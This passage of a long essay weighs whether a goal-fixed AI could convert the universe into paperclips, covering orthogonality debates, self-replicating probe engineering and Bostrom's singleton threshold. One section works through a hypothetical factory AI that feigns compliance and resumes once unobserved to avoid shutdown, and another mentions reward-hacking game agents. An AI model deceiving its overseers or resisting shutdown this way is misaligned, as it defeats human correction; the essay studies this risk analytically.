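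Häggström is less convincing about people. He suggests that we change our goals because we are confused about what our final goals are, and that the nearest human equivalent of the paperclip maximiser is a drug addict who robs his own mother. Another possibility is that minds able to learn about almost anything tend not to have one fixed final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow view, Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never really had paperclips as its final goal. He concedes that this is a little circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

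### If there are moral facts to discover

The reply also fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe without removing it.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung notes that parts of the combination are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% favoured internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it.

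Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect us. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to behave well. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making genuine moral judgements. They can say the same of a machine that declares killing to be wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but the machine would still have killed everyone.

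According to Dung, critics of the orthogonality thesis need to show that a system must have certain goals to have or learn certain abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes close to claiming this. It argues that evolved intelligence is closely connected to values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, and it therefore calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic". That may be true of organisms, but engineers can train machines in other ways. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Dung points out that this works for many different rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle indefinitely, scoring points without playing the game as its designers intended.

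Dung leaves open whether such a wide choice of rewards could also produce the full range of skills a superintelligence would have, and his evidence may not apply to systems trained by other methods. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) similarly treats the danger as a problem with reward-maximising designs and not with AI in general.

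So Häggström has a good case that a very capable system could keep an absurd goal, but he hasn't shown that one probably would. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation from the claim that it is about equally likely to come with any motivation. The first claim is enough for asking what could carry out a universe-scale conversion, but estimating the risk requires something closer to the second.

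### Why AlphaZero stays at the chessboard

Even a system that never questions its goal needs one that takes it beyond its original task. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue that a specialised system can't acquire such a goal by itself. Their main example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess.

Jebari and Lundborg rely on a distinction between beliefs and desires. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, while a desire disposes an agent to make the world a certain way. Beliefs are often compared to a map and desires to destinations, and improving the map doesn't give you a destination. Neither requires consciousness. Jebari and Lundborg are willing to attribute both to a thermostat if that helps predict what it does.

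An agent can check a belief against the world, for example by looking out of the window to see whether it is raining, but it can't check in the same way whether it should want rain. A new desire has to come from desires the agent already has, as when a hungry rabbit sees some salad and wants to eat it, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.

Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. Hunger is productive, but AlphaZero's desire isn't, because it concerns only the arrangement of pieces on a digital board. A program that wanted to win chess matches out in the world might try to persuade people to play against it, but AlphaZero can derive at most a desire to make a particular move. They argue that an unproductive desire can't give rise to a more productive one, so AlphaZero could improve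 at chess forever without becoming a general agent, whereas a cat is already a general agent despite not being very intelligent.

If this is right, it rules out what Jebari and Lundborg call spontaneous emergence, in which a specialised system becomes a general agent merely by getting better at its job. Accidental emergence, in which people give a broad goal to a system that seems too weak to be dangerous, would still be possible. Their example is "Iron Ore AI", which has the goal of producing pig iron. As it learns more, it discovers that there is ore under people's houses and that the residents object to moving. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, but they don't claim to have proved it.

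They also concede that a desire to maximise the number of paperclips is very productive. It could lead a machine to learn chess, if that helped, or to remove anyone who got in the way. Their argument therefore does not count against the paperclip maximiser.

The argument is also less reassuring than it looks, because "outside influence" is a broad category that includes training, and training on many different tasks might give a system a broad goal that nobody wrote down. Companies now build AI agents to carry out all kinds of instructions, so general agency doesn't have to emerge by accident. The argument still supports the point that a system with a few strong skills would use them to acquire the rest only if it already had a goal that the other skills would serve.

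### Who is left to carry out the conversion

If Pinker, Loosemore or Müller and Cannon are right, a true superintelligence would not fill the accessible universe with paperclips, and only a system that lacked some part of intelligence would try. This would support Pearce only if such a system could also succeed.

The forum post *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* imagines testing every algorithm that could run on finite hardware in a simulated Earth and picking the one that makes the most paperclips. The winner couldn't question its goal, because that would reduce its output. The post concludes that the winner might therefore be a bundle of special-purpose systems and not a general intelligence. But in the discussion below the post, the author says that an army run by a general intelligence would usually beat one run by such a bundle, because breadth helps in ways nobody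 can foresee. If breadth helps that much, the bundle wouldn't win the paperclip contest either. The winner would have every general ability that helped it make paperclips, and would lack only the tendency to abandon that goal.

Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. But on their account, a system would have to widen its frame to go beyond a task such as playing Go, and a system that could do this could also question its goal. This suggests that perhaps no system would convert the universe into paperclips.

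The answer then depends on whether instrumental skill is enough. If Häggström is right, skill at reaching given ends extends to physics, strategy and psychology whenever they affect the result, and a system with enough of it could convert the accessible universe without questioning its goal. But such a system would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, or come very close. Its competence would be broad, and it would be narrow only in having a single goal and perhaps in not understanding what that goal means to anyone.

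The objection works only if the goal is absurd, so it may not apply to utilitronium, because a classical utilitarian doesn't think maximising pleasure is absurd. A machine that reflected on its goals might therefore reject paperclips and choose utilitronium, as Pearce thought an idealised superintelligence conceivably might. Häggström notes that Bostrom's 2014 book raises the same possibility, with a compromise like Pearce's that would spare the Milky Way.

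### A machine that knows why we object

Suppose a company gives its factory-management system the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The owner later tells it to stop because the warehouse is full, she only wanted paperclips to sell them, and a hospital needs the steel. The system understands all this, can predict her next sentence, and could argue her case better than she does.

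The system has three options, and the figures here are invented. If it refuses openly, there is a 90% chance that she cuts the power, which leaves a total of a million paperclips, and a 10% chance that it keeps control and eventually makes a trillion. The expected total is about 100 billion. If it accepts her reasons and adopts her goals, the total is a million. If it apologises, stops for a month and starts again when she is no longer watching, it has an even chance of making the trillion. It chooses this option because the expected total, about 500 billion, is the highest of the three.

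Her objection has changed only P, the probability that she cuts the power, and not U, which counts paperclips. If the system understood her even better, it would predict her actions more accurately, but it would still rank its options by the number of paperclips.

Pearce would say that it doesn't fully understand her, because someone who grasped what was at stake for her would care. Even if he is right, this lack of understanding makes the system less likely to succeed only if it worsens the system's predictions, which it might. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations develop together, so that removing one could seriously damage the other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as part of the evidence. But he doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible without morality, and a machine might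 learn to predict people in ways that psychopaths don't.

If the system couldn't model objections at all, her reasons still wouldn't persuade it, but it would also fail to predict that she might turn it off. It would work in the open towards the trillion paperclips it predicts, and would probably be turned off after making a million. This inability is a serious handicap as long as someone can turn the system off, but it might not matter on a lifeless planet.

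## Which tasks make up the conversion, and which of them need general intelligence?

On a lifeless planet, no owner could cut the machine's power, but the machine would still have to find ore, refine it, build everything it needed (including more of itself) and send copies to other stars. Many of these jobs look mechanical, and some natural processes have very large effects without any intelligence.

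### Large changes that nobody planned

Cyanobacteria are microbes that live on sunlight and give off oxygen as waste. More than two billion years ago, they began to fill the Earth's atmosphere with oxygen by multiplying wherever they found water and light. Some engineers have worried that microscopic machines could spread in a similar way but much faster, turning living matter into copies of themselves. Such machines would need the right raw materials. Copying also gives off heat, so a fast outbreak would warm its surroundings and give people a chance to notice. Neither the microbes nor the machines would get far from Earth, because they depend on one kind of habitat (cyanobacteria would die on Mercury, for example).

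Vacuum decay would avoid this problem. Some theories in physics allow that empty space isn't in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could form, expand at almost the speed of light and destroy every atom it met. That would change the accessible universe more completely than any machine could. But the bubble would spread because the space inside it had lower energy, and physics alone would determine what it left behind, so nobody could use one to make a chosen product such as paperclips.

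To make paperclips from iron ore, something has to use energy to separate the iron from the rock and bend it, and it has to do this in places that differ from one another. Cyanobacteria use sunlight to build something complicated from a plan, but they can only build more cyanobacteria.

Living things show that self-copying doesn't require thought. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) uses them to estimate how small a self-copying machine could be. It describes an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns, and the smallest acorns weigh about a gram. Because an acorn has help from soil, air and rain, the paper allows 30 grams for its machine, including the computer and arms. Its upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

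Their method is exploratory engineering, which means working out what future engineers could plausibly build within known physics. They assume that anything that happens in nature can eventually happen under human control, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. The second assumption grants much of what a defender of narrow systems would otherwise have to show, but it doesn't specify how intelligent the automation has to be.

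### Finding ore and refining it

A newly arrived probe has to find out what materials are available. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) expects it to look for asteroids and moons with accessible raw materials, build small craft to survey the rest of the planetary system, choose a base, and only then copy itself.

Much of the prospecting could follow a checklist, because rock seems to be similar in different places. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, cites observations of white dwarfs (the remains of burnt-out stars) that have swallowed small planetary bodies. The debris is mostly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, much like our own asteroids. These stars are a small sample from one part of one galaxy, all within about 650 light-years of us, but the underlying chemistry should be the same elsewhere.

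Refining suits a fixed procedure even better. In the carbonyl process, carbon monoxide reacts with nickel at 55 °C and atmospheric pressure, and with iron at 175 °C and about a hundred times that pressure. Each reaction produces a gas, which the machine can draw off and turn back into metal. Refineries on Earth have purified nickel this way for more than a century. The machine has to control temperature and pressure, but it can do so without any understanding of how the nickel will be used.

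Other materials are harder to work with. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) consider adapting the probe's design to local resources to be the main challenge for its AI. Asteroids, comets and moons differ in composition and in how easily a machine can mine them. One way around this is to use crude processes that work on nearly anything, such as sintering, which heats powdered rock until the grains stick together. The resulting parts tend to be weaker than specialised ones, so a probe that relies on these processes must be designed to work with weaker parts.

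The site also matters. Ellery thinks asteroids make a poor base because different materials lie in different orbits and loose rock is hard to handle in almost no gravity. He prefers a large moon. He cites an estimate that only one rocky planet in twelve has a moon as large as ours, though he expects smaller moons to be much more common. A procedure written for our Moon would therefore need alternatives for systems without a large moon. The designers could supply these in advance for every situation they thought of.

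### Making every part

The logic of self-copying is simple, and Hein and Baxter set it out using von Neumann's theory. Suppose that *I* is a set of instructions, *A* is a machine that copies instructions, and *B* is a machine that builds whatever the instructions describe. If *I* describes both machines, then

*I* + *A* → a second *I*

*I* + *B* → a second *A* and a second *B*

Together they produce a complete second system, and neither machine has to understand *I*. But the arrows hide all the manufacturing.

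The copier would probably be a collection of machines. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) describes one made up of robots that explore and gather materials, a slow assembler that turns the materials into components, and a factory. The probe carries only the robots and the assembler, which build the factory on arrival. The factory then builds more robots and assemblers, along with surveying and communication equipment.

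The system must make every part, or nearly every part, because even a small shortfall becomes enormous at this scale. A factory might produce 99% of its own mass and import the remaining 1% as computer chips and precision bearings. If such factories used up a planet as massive as Mercury, they would need imports weighing about a twentieth as much as our Moon. A probe that brought a thousand spare processors from home could equip only a thousand copies before it had to stop.

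Ellery deals with this by keeping the technology simple. He prefers common minerals, and his proposed power source is based on the Magnox reactor, an early British design that runs on unenriched uranium. He would adapt it to use thorium mined on the Moon. Its control rods normally contain steel with a little molybdenum and manganese, which are scarce there and hard to extract, so he would leave out both metals and adjust the design. That is reasonable, but somebody has to know what the molybdenum does before deciding to leave it out. If Ellery makes the decision on Earth, the probe can follow it without understanding it. If the probe runs short of something he didn't anticipate, it would have to make a similar decision itself.

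Chips are probably the hardest parts to make on site. Hein and Baxter say that a group of probes with similar computing power would be more robust than one clever main probe with simple helpers, but the group would have to reproduce its computing hardware from local materials, which might be difficult. The simpler the chips a probe can make, the less computing power its descendants will have. If a probe can solve unfamiliar problems only because it carries processors it can't manufacture, its descendants won't have that ability.

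Nobody appears to have built a machine that makes all its own parts from rock, though there are partial demonstrations. Programs that print their own code have existed for years, and the self-copying robots that Hein and Baxter describe assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated parts. Ellery cites his own group's experiments on extracting silica, alumina and aluminium from imitation lunar soil. NASA produced a design for a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, and later studies for the agency concluded that at least a basic kind of self-replicating machine is feasible. Hein and Baxter still think considerable engineering problems remain.

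### Powering the work

Armstrong and Sandberg propose getting the energy by taking Mercury apart. Half of the planet would be made into thin reflectors that orbit the sun as a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors that captures most of a star's light.

The gravitational energy holding Mercury together is about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The sun gives off that much in 80 minutes, but very little of it hits the planet. Even if machines on Mercury could use all the sunlight that falls there, they would take roughly 340,000 years to lift the whole planet into space. The plan avoids this delay by launching collectors early and beaming their power back to the mine.

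The assumptions behind the plan allow a rough version of the sum:

- The mine starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, and a third of it becomes usable power, which gives about 3 billion watts.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 million joules per kilogram. That is some 33 kilograms a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years.
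- Half of the material is suitable for collectors, at about 4 kilograms per square metre. It is enough for roughly 670 square kilometres.

One five-year cycle multiplies the collecting area several hundred times, and the collectors would surround the sun after about six cycles. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, the process takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is dismantled in the last four years.

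The simulation models the growth in power and assumes that the mining and processing machinery keeps up. The paper also mentions some complications: Mercury's deeper layers contain more iron than the surface, the core is hot and might need cooling, and the collectors become harder to place as the orbits fill up. No one has ever mined a planet's core, and it seems unlikely that anyone could write a complete procedure for doing so without having tried it. But once someone had used judgement to solve the problems at Mercury, the solutions could go into the instructions for every later probe and be reused on a very large number of similar planets.

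### Launching and braking

The swarm would power fixed launchers such as coilguns, which use magnetic coils to accelerate a probe, so the probe doesn't have to carry fuel for its departure. It still has to carry a rocket to stop, which is why a 30-gram machine needs a much heavier vehicle.

The mass follows from the relativistic rocket equation,

Δ*v* = *c* tanh[(*I*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)]

where Δ*v* is the change in speed, *c* is the speed of light, *I* measures the performance of the rocket, *m*₀ is the mass before braking and *m*₁ the mass left at the end. Because of the logarithm, a little more speed can require an enormous amount of extra fuel. A fission rocket could stop a 30-gram machine from half the speed of light if the probe started at about 31 tonnes. From 99% of the speed of light, the starting mass would be greater than Jupiter's. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each type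 of rocket to a speed that it can handle.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Swarm output needed for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The energy figures include spare probes because some may hit dust on the way. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade, so the plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy. At the lower speeds, two are enough. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would use about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's energy output. That is still very little time on a cosmic scale, so a heavier probe would not make the plan impractical.

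The galaxy counts are estimates based on the average density of bright galaxies. Even the fastest probes would reach only about 2% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe. Probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light would reach fewer than a fifth as many galaxies as probes travelling at 99%, though the slower conversion could still be vast.

Inside one galaxy, speed matters much less. Barlow's probes travel at only 1% of the speed of light. If *v* is a probe's speed, *T* the time it takes to build a factory and send out new probes, and *h* the longest distance it can cross in one hop, the frontier moves at

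*v* / (1 + *vT*/*h*)

A thousand years of construction at each stop would hardly slow the frontier, because each hop of 100 light-years takes ten thousand years. The frontier would move at ten elevenths of the probe's own speed and cross the galaxy in around ten million years.

The journey itself calls for little intelligence. In the lecture abstract *Hybrid Symbolic-Neural Approaches to Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Missions*, Ellery suggests that largely pre-programmed methods may be enough for the crossing. The hardware, however, would have to be extraordinarily durable to survive a voyage of billions of years.

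Arrival is less predictable. We see a distant galaxy as it was when its light set out, perhaps billions of years ago, and the probe will need billions more to get there, so nobody can tell it in advance which star to stop at. It has to find one with planets or asteroids and work out a route while still moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it can do this reliably, since planets are common. A specialised program might well be able to, as the task is mostly astronomy and navigation, which are narrow skills by ordinary standards.

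### Copying and the arithmetic of growth

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make a complete copy of itself, and each copy can do the same. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, which is 3.3 × 10¹⁸ times the mass of the factory. Since 2⁶² is about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, the factories would outweigh the planet after 62 doublings. Starting with Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram machine would take only 22 more doublings.

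The time this takes depends on how fast the factory copies itself. Ellery's projection for the Moon uses a six-month cycle, in which a 10-tonne module grows to 20 tonnes and builds two new 10-tonne modules. The number of modules triples each cycle, reaching about 1.5 million after 13 cycles, or six and a half years. If the 100-tonne factory only doubled every six months, it would reach the mass of Mercury after 62 doublings, or 31 years. Freitas's 1980 probe would need 500 years to reproduce, largely because it would accumulate fuel so slowly. At that rate, 62 doublings would take 31,000 years, which is still far less than the time needed to reach another galaxy.

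No one has demonstrated either rate with a real machine, and Ellery's six months is an assumption. The exact figure matters little over cosmic time, though, because by this calculation a system that copied itself a thousand times more slowly than he expects would still finish early.

Once copying works, scale adds little difficulty, except that growth changes the conditions in which the copies have to work. Ellery's full-grown modules each need two megawatts. If they ran on sunlight with perfect efficiency, Mercury could support about 85 billion of them. They would weigh only about five billionths as much as the planet, and the 100-tonne factory would reach that limit after 34 doublings. After that, making more factories on the surface would be useless. The system would have to build collectors in space, which is a different job and requires different machines.

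A stored plan can include the change, as an acorn's genes include instructions for leaves as well as roots. But whoever wrote the plan would have to foresee the change, along with the waste heat, the crowded orbits and the exposed core. Copying one factory successfully would not show that the plan worked for the later stages. Even if the machines could do the work, the plan would also have to be copied through all those doublings without dangerous errors.

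### From factories to paperclips

Most studies of self-replicating probes stop well before conversion. Barlow wants to explore the galaxy and would use at most a handful of minor planets and comets in each system. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) notes that what the probes do after they are sent is a further question.

In universe-scale conversion, most of the work remains after the planets have been dismantled. The sun contains more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass, so a machine that turned every planet, moon and asteroid into paperclips would have converted less than 0.2% of that mass. Lifting the material out of the sun would take as much energy as the sun emits in tens of millions of years. A machine that kept running for that long could collect the energy. But the task differs from taking Mercury apart in more than scale, because the machine can't land on the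 sun and also relies on it for power.

The sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, and only about a thousandth of it is iron. A system that could only refine and bend iron would run out of suitable material almost at once. Turning the rest into steel would require fusing light elements into heavier ones on a huge scale. Paperclips are therefore easy to specify but hard to make in a universe that is mostly hydrogen. Utilitronium might be easier to make if its recipe allowed for common elements, but nobody knows whether it would.

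Read strictly, "most of the matter" could also make the task harder still, because much of the ordinary matter in the universe is thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to build with dark matter, which outweighs ordinary matter about five to one. This strict version of the conversion may be impossible for any system, however intelligent. In a looser version, the system converts the planets and stars of every galaxy it reaches, and it is at least possible to outline how that could physically be done.

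The easiest product to make would be the machine itself. A replicator that made only more replicators would need no separate final stage, and it would fill every suitable planet with copies of itself, like a bacterium that could live on bare rock and travel between planets. It would not convert the stars unless somebody had also given it a way to mine them.

### How much would be unfamiliar?

The mathematician Barlow argues most directly that a narrow system would be enough. He says a probe's AI would have to answer questions such as what an asteroid contains and whether the probe can move the material to the factory. These require a very high level of skill, but "within fairly narrow parameters", so the machine wouldn't need human initiative or overall judgement. He adds that we might want to limit its intelligence even if we could build something cleverer. He also says that the AI required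 was far beyond anything possible in 2012.

Barlow's probes, however, stay in radio contact with Earth through a chain of earlier colonies, reporting what they find and receiving revised instructions. If a probe finds complex life, it waits for Earth to decide what it should do. Barlow can keep the probes' decisions narrow partly because people on Earth make the others. That might work within a few hundred light-years of Earth, but a probe in another galaxy could wait billions of years for an answer, and might never get one because of cosmic expansion.

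Hein and Baxter expect a pre-programmed probe to do badly in unfamiliar places. They use a measure of general intelligence that Goertzel proposed:

Π = Σ ν(*μ*) × γ(*g*, *μ*) × *V*(*μ*, *g*)

Here *V* is how well the system achieves goal *g* in environment *μ*, and ν and γ are the weights given to each environment and each goal. The sum runs over all environments and goals. Hein and Baxter claim that, for an AI trained only on conditions in our solar system, *V* is close to zero in any environment that doesn't resemble its training data. Its score therefore also approaches zero as the new environments become less like the ones it was trained on.

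The formula is an assumption, not a measurement, and it reflects the AI of 2018. Systems trained on much broader data have since managed many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. The formula also doesn't specify how different other star systems are. If Ellery is right that rocks are much the same everywhere, the chemistry of a distant moon might be quite similar to what a program had learned from lunar soil and meteorites, though the layout of the star system and most of the accidents there would be new.

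Hein and Baxter set a much higher intelligence requirement for self-replicating probes than Barlow does. They put these probes in a class that can also plan its own scientific research, and they expect probes that build human habitats to need at least as much intelligence. They estimate that a spacecraft with roughly the computing power of a human brain would have a mass of dozens to hundreds of tonnes with 2050s technology. That is much more than 30 grams, but below Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit. A 30-gram machine could perhaps build a large computer after landing, but it would first have to prospect, mine and make chips without that computer's help.

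Some of the intelligence in these proposals would be unnecessary for conversion. Ellery says in his lecture that exploring another star system will require near-human abilities, but a converter doesn't need to study what it finds. The probe in his 2025 paper might trade with any intelligent residents and leave gifts for species that haven't evolved yet. Barlow's probe has to recognise complex life to avoid disturbing it, and a habitat builder has to keep people alive. A paperclip maximiser on an uninhabited world can skip all of these tasks.

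Even so, Ellery says in a 2025 paper that a self-replicating probe needs a sufficiently capable AI, and that its designers should restrict the AI's broader abilities for safety. He doubts that language models are suitable, because they learn from human text and lack the experience of sensing and moving in the physical world. Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* reports his conclusion that current systems can't provide the abilities interstellar missions will need. He suggests combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning instead.

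Present-day missions support his caution. Stahl (2025), in *Exploration on autopilot*, writes that every active space mission relies on human control, and that teams of experts often intervene to keep probes on track. According to Hein and Baxter, a probe with a navigation failure may put itself into a safe mode, a Mars rover stops or backs away from an unexpected obstacle, and a machine that meets something really new waits for orders. These craft still need human help, even though their jobs are far simpler than building a chip factory out of moon dust.

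But a self-replicating system can keep expanding after losing nearly all its probes, whereas a mission with one rover ends if the rover is lost. Ellery notes that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. If each factory sends out a thousand probes, the system keeps spreading even when 998 of them are lost, because two new factories replace every old one. Oak trees reproduce in much the same way, losing most of their acorns and having no control over where the acorns land.

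Sending many probes makes up for random failures, such as a collision with dust or a bad landing, but it doesn't help if the procedure is wrong for the place. Suppose the instructions require a rocky moon with thorium near the surface, and a star has only icy moons. Every probe sent there will fail, because they all have the same instructions. An engineer with general intelligence might think of another way to build a power station. A narrow system could skip that star, and it could still convert most of the accessible universe if most stars suited its instructions. Nobody has examined enough stars closely to know whether most of them do.

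## How capable must the system be if nothing opposes it?

A system that can learn could still use a star with only icy moons, because it could spend a few thousand years designing a different power station. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a system needs very little ability at the start if it can acquire the rest later and nobody interferes.

He calls the minimum the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A set of capabilities exceeds it if and only if a wise singleton with those capabilities could colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. A singleton, as before, is internally coordinated and faces no intelligent opposition or competition. "Wise" means "sufficiently patient and savvy about existential risks" to take proper account of the very long-term consequences of its actions. Existential risks are dangers, such as extinction, that would permanently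 destroy its prospects. A wise singleton need not have good goals, and could want nothing but paperclips.

The definition concerns what Bostrom calls indirect reach, which includes everything a system could do after using its present abilities to develop new ones. Direct reach covers only what the system can already do. He stresses in an endnote that settling other galaxies is far beyond our direct reach.

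### How much is at stake

Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations. The sum runs as follows:

- Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10²⁰ stars.
- Collectors around a star like the sun would capture about 10²⁶ watts.
- Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature, each star could therefore power roughly 10⁴⁷ operations a second.
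- All the stars together could power about 10⁶⁷ operations a second, and a typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds.

Simulating a human brain for a century might take 10²⁷ operations, so 10⁸⁵ operations would be enough for 10⁵⁸ simulated lives. Bostrom thinks the true number of operations is probably larger, partly because a civilisation could wait for the universe to cool, which would reduce the energy each operation needs. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) disputes this benefit, arguing that a civilisation has no reason to wait unless it already controls all accessible matter well enough to stop every process that wastes usable energy. This removes one reason for raising the estimate but doesn't lower it.

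The estimate assumes that the stars keep burning inside their collectors. A singleton could do all this computation while leaving nearly all of each star's mass untouched, whereas a paperclip maximiser would still have most of the matter left to convert. Exceeding the threshold is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a system could turn everything into one substance, although a system with that much energy would be well placed to continue.

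### Why the threshold might be low

Bostrom's main example is present-day humanity. He argues that if we were united, patient and careful, we could eventually re-engineer much of the accessible universe, starting with only the technology and intelligence we have now. We would postpone dangerous inventions such as synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Meanwhile, we would improve our education, information technology and collective decision-making, and use them to review our options thoroughly. We could take our time because natural threats to our survival are small over the relevant period.

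Waiting would also cost very little territory. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives the greatest distance that something leaving today at the speed of light could cover as

*R*ₘₐₓ = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*) ≈ 16.6 billion light-years

where the integral runs from today into the infinite future and *a* is the size of the universe relative to its size now. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within that distance the "affectable universe". Since *a* equals 1 today, each year of delay takes about one light-year off the radius. A delay of a million years would lose us only about 0.02% of the volume.

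Bostrom suggests that our species passed the threshold soon after it evolved. He says that twenty thousand years ago, people with stone axes, bone tools and fire perhaps already had an excellent chance of surviving to the present. He admits this is odd to say, because they could not have formed a singleton. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter objected that these people were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern humans with the internet. Another replied that, unlike chimpanzees, they had spread across the planet.

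In this example, the indirect reach of Stone Age people includes everything their descendants might invent. The threshold therefore measures how capable a system must be at the start, not what must exist by the time it finishes.

One of those inventions might be superintelligence. Bostrom treats humanity's indirect reach as equal to a superintelligence's because he supposes that we could eventually create one. The patient humanity he describes postpones machine intelligence but doesn't renounce it. So even if we exceed the threshold, a superintelligence might still do most of what the conversion requires.

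Armstrong and Sandberg offer better evidence that we could do this without a superintelligence. They assume that humans will have artificial intelligence and self-replicating machines within a few millennia, but allow that these might be programmed cells or modified animal brains. They also describe Freitas's 1980 probe as requiring only "basic AI".

Bostrom suspects that there are some problems no number of ordinary humans could solve. These would have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone could check separately. Most of the engineering in a conversion doesn't seem to be like that. Engineers could test whether a refinery produces pure nickel, and they could try a probe on a nearby star before sending one to another galaxy. Mining a star might be harder to break into steps, but a civilisation with millions of years to experiment has a good chance of finding a way.

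### Would a few strong skills be enough?

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, some skill sets "strong in only a few narrow areas" would also exceed the threshold. Bostrom himself writes of "limited forms of superintelligence" and adds that they would need some means of acting on the world. If people were around, a screen might be enough, because the system could use it to instruct a human accomplice.

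Such systems wouldn't stay narrow for long, since they would use their strongest skills to acquire the rest. According to Bostrom, creating a machine with even one "superpower", such as being far better than the rest of civilisation at strategy, appears to be "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as creating human-level general intelligence.

### Could a narrow system be "wise"?

Being savvy about existential risks is itself a capability, although the definition counts it as wisdom. It is probably a broad capability, since the dangers could come from asteroids, exhausted ore, a badly designed machine or a physics experiment. The threshold looks low partly because the definition puts some of the hardest requirements under "wise" instead of under the system's capabilities.

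A programmer can easily make a system patient by having it value a paperclip produced in a billion years as much as one produced today, and nothing suggests that it would get bored. Making it prudent is harder, because a system that knows only about mining and metallurgy wouldn't recognise a threat from outside those fields.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) sets out the difficulty mathematically. Let *p*ₙ be the chance that a system survives period *n*, given that it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving forever is the product

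*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × …

which is greater than zero only if the later terms approach 1 quickly enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system faces a 0.1% risk of destruction every century. Its chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 22,000. If it learns enough to halve that risk every 100,000 years, its chance of lasting forever is about 13.5%. The paper concludes that a single intelligent system has to keep improving its understanding of its surroundings, and must also predict its own behaviour well enough not to destroy itself.

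A narrow system may still be enough, because the paper also describes an alternative, which is to make many independent copies and count the survival of any one as success. If a thousand colonies each independently had an even chance of dying out, the chance of losing all of them would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The colonies wouldn't need to understand what was killing the others. Bostrom's singleton also needs to last on one planet only long enough to spread.

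Designers could also build in other precautions, such as requiring the system to test each new machine on an isolated asteroid and keep the old design in use until the new one had worked for a thousand years. A narrow system could follow such rules without understanding their purpose. The rules would protect it from the kinds of accident its designers had foreseen and many they hadn't, but not from a fault that every copy shared or a disaster that struck before the system had spread. So a narrow system could probably be wise enough if somebody with broader judgement had done much of the thinking beforehand.

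Human prudence could also limit expansion. *Sustainability* (2007) argues that lasting sustainability requires strict control over resource use in a very complex society, which is "largely beyond our capabilities". It adds that any civilisation that achieved this would have zero growth and therefore much less reason to colonise the galaxy. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) is less pessimistic, allowing that the limits to exponential growth may lie beyond one planet, so a civilisation might grow safely until it had filled its solar system.

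Bostrom expects a wise singleton above the threshold to almost always keep gaining capability until it reaches an extremely high level. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* doubted that extinction and cosmic expansion are the only likely outcomes and suggested that a society could settle into a stable, sustainable state. That seems a real possibility for people, and it makes them less likely to expand. But it doesn't show that they would be unable to expand, which is what the threshold concerns.

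### What "singleton" removes

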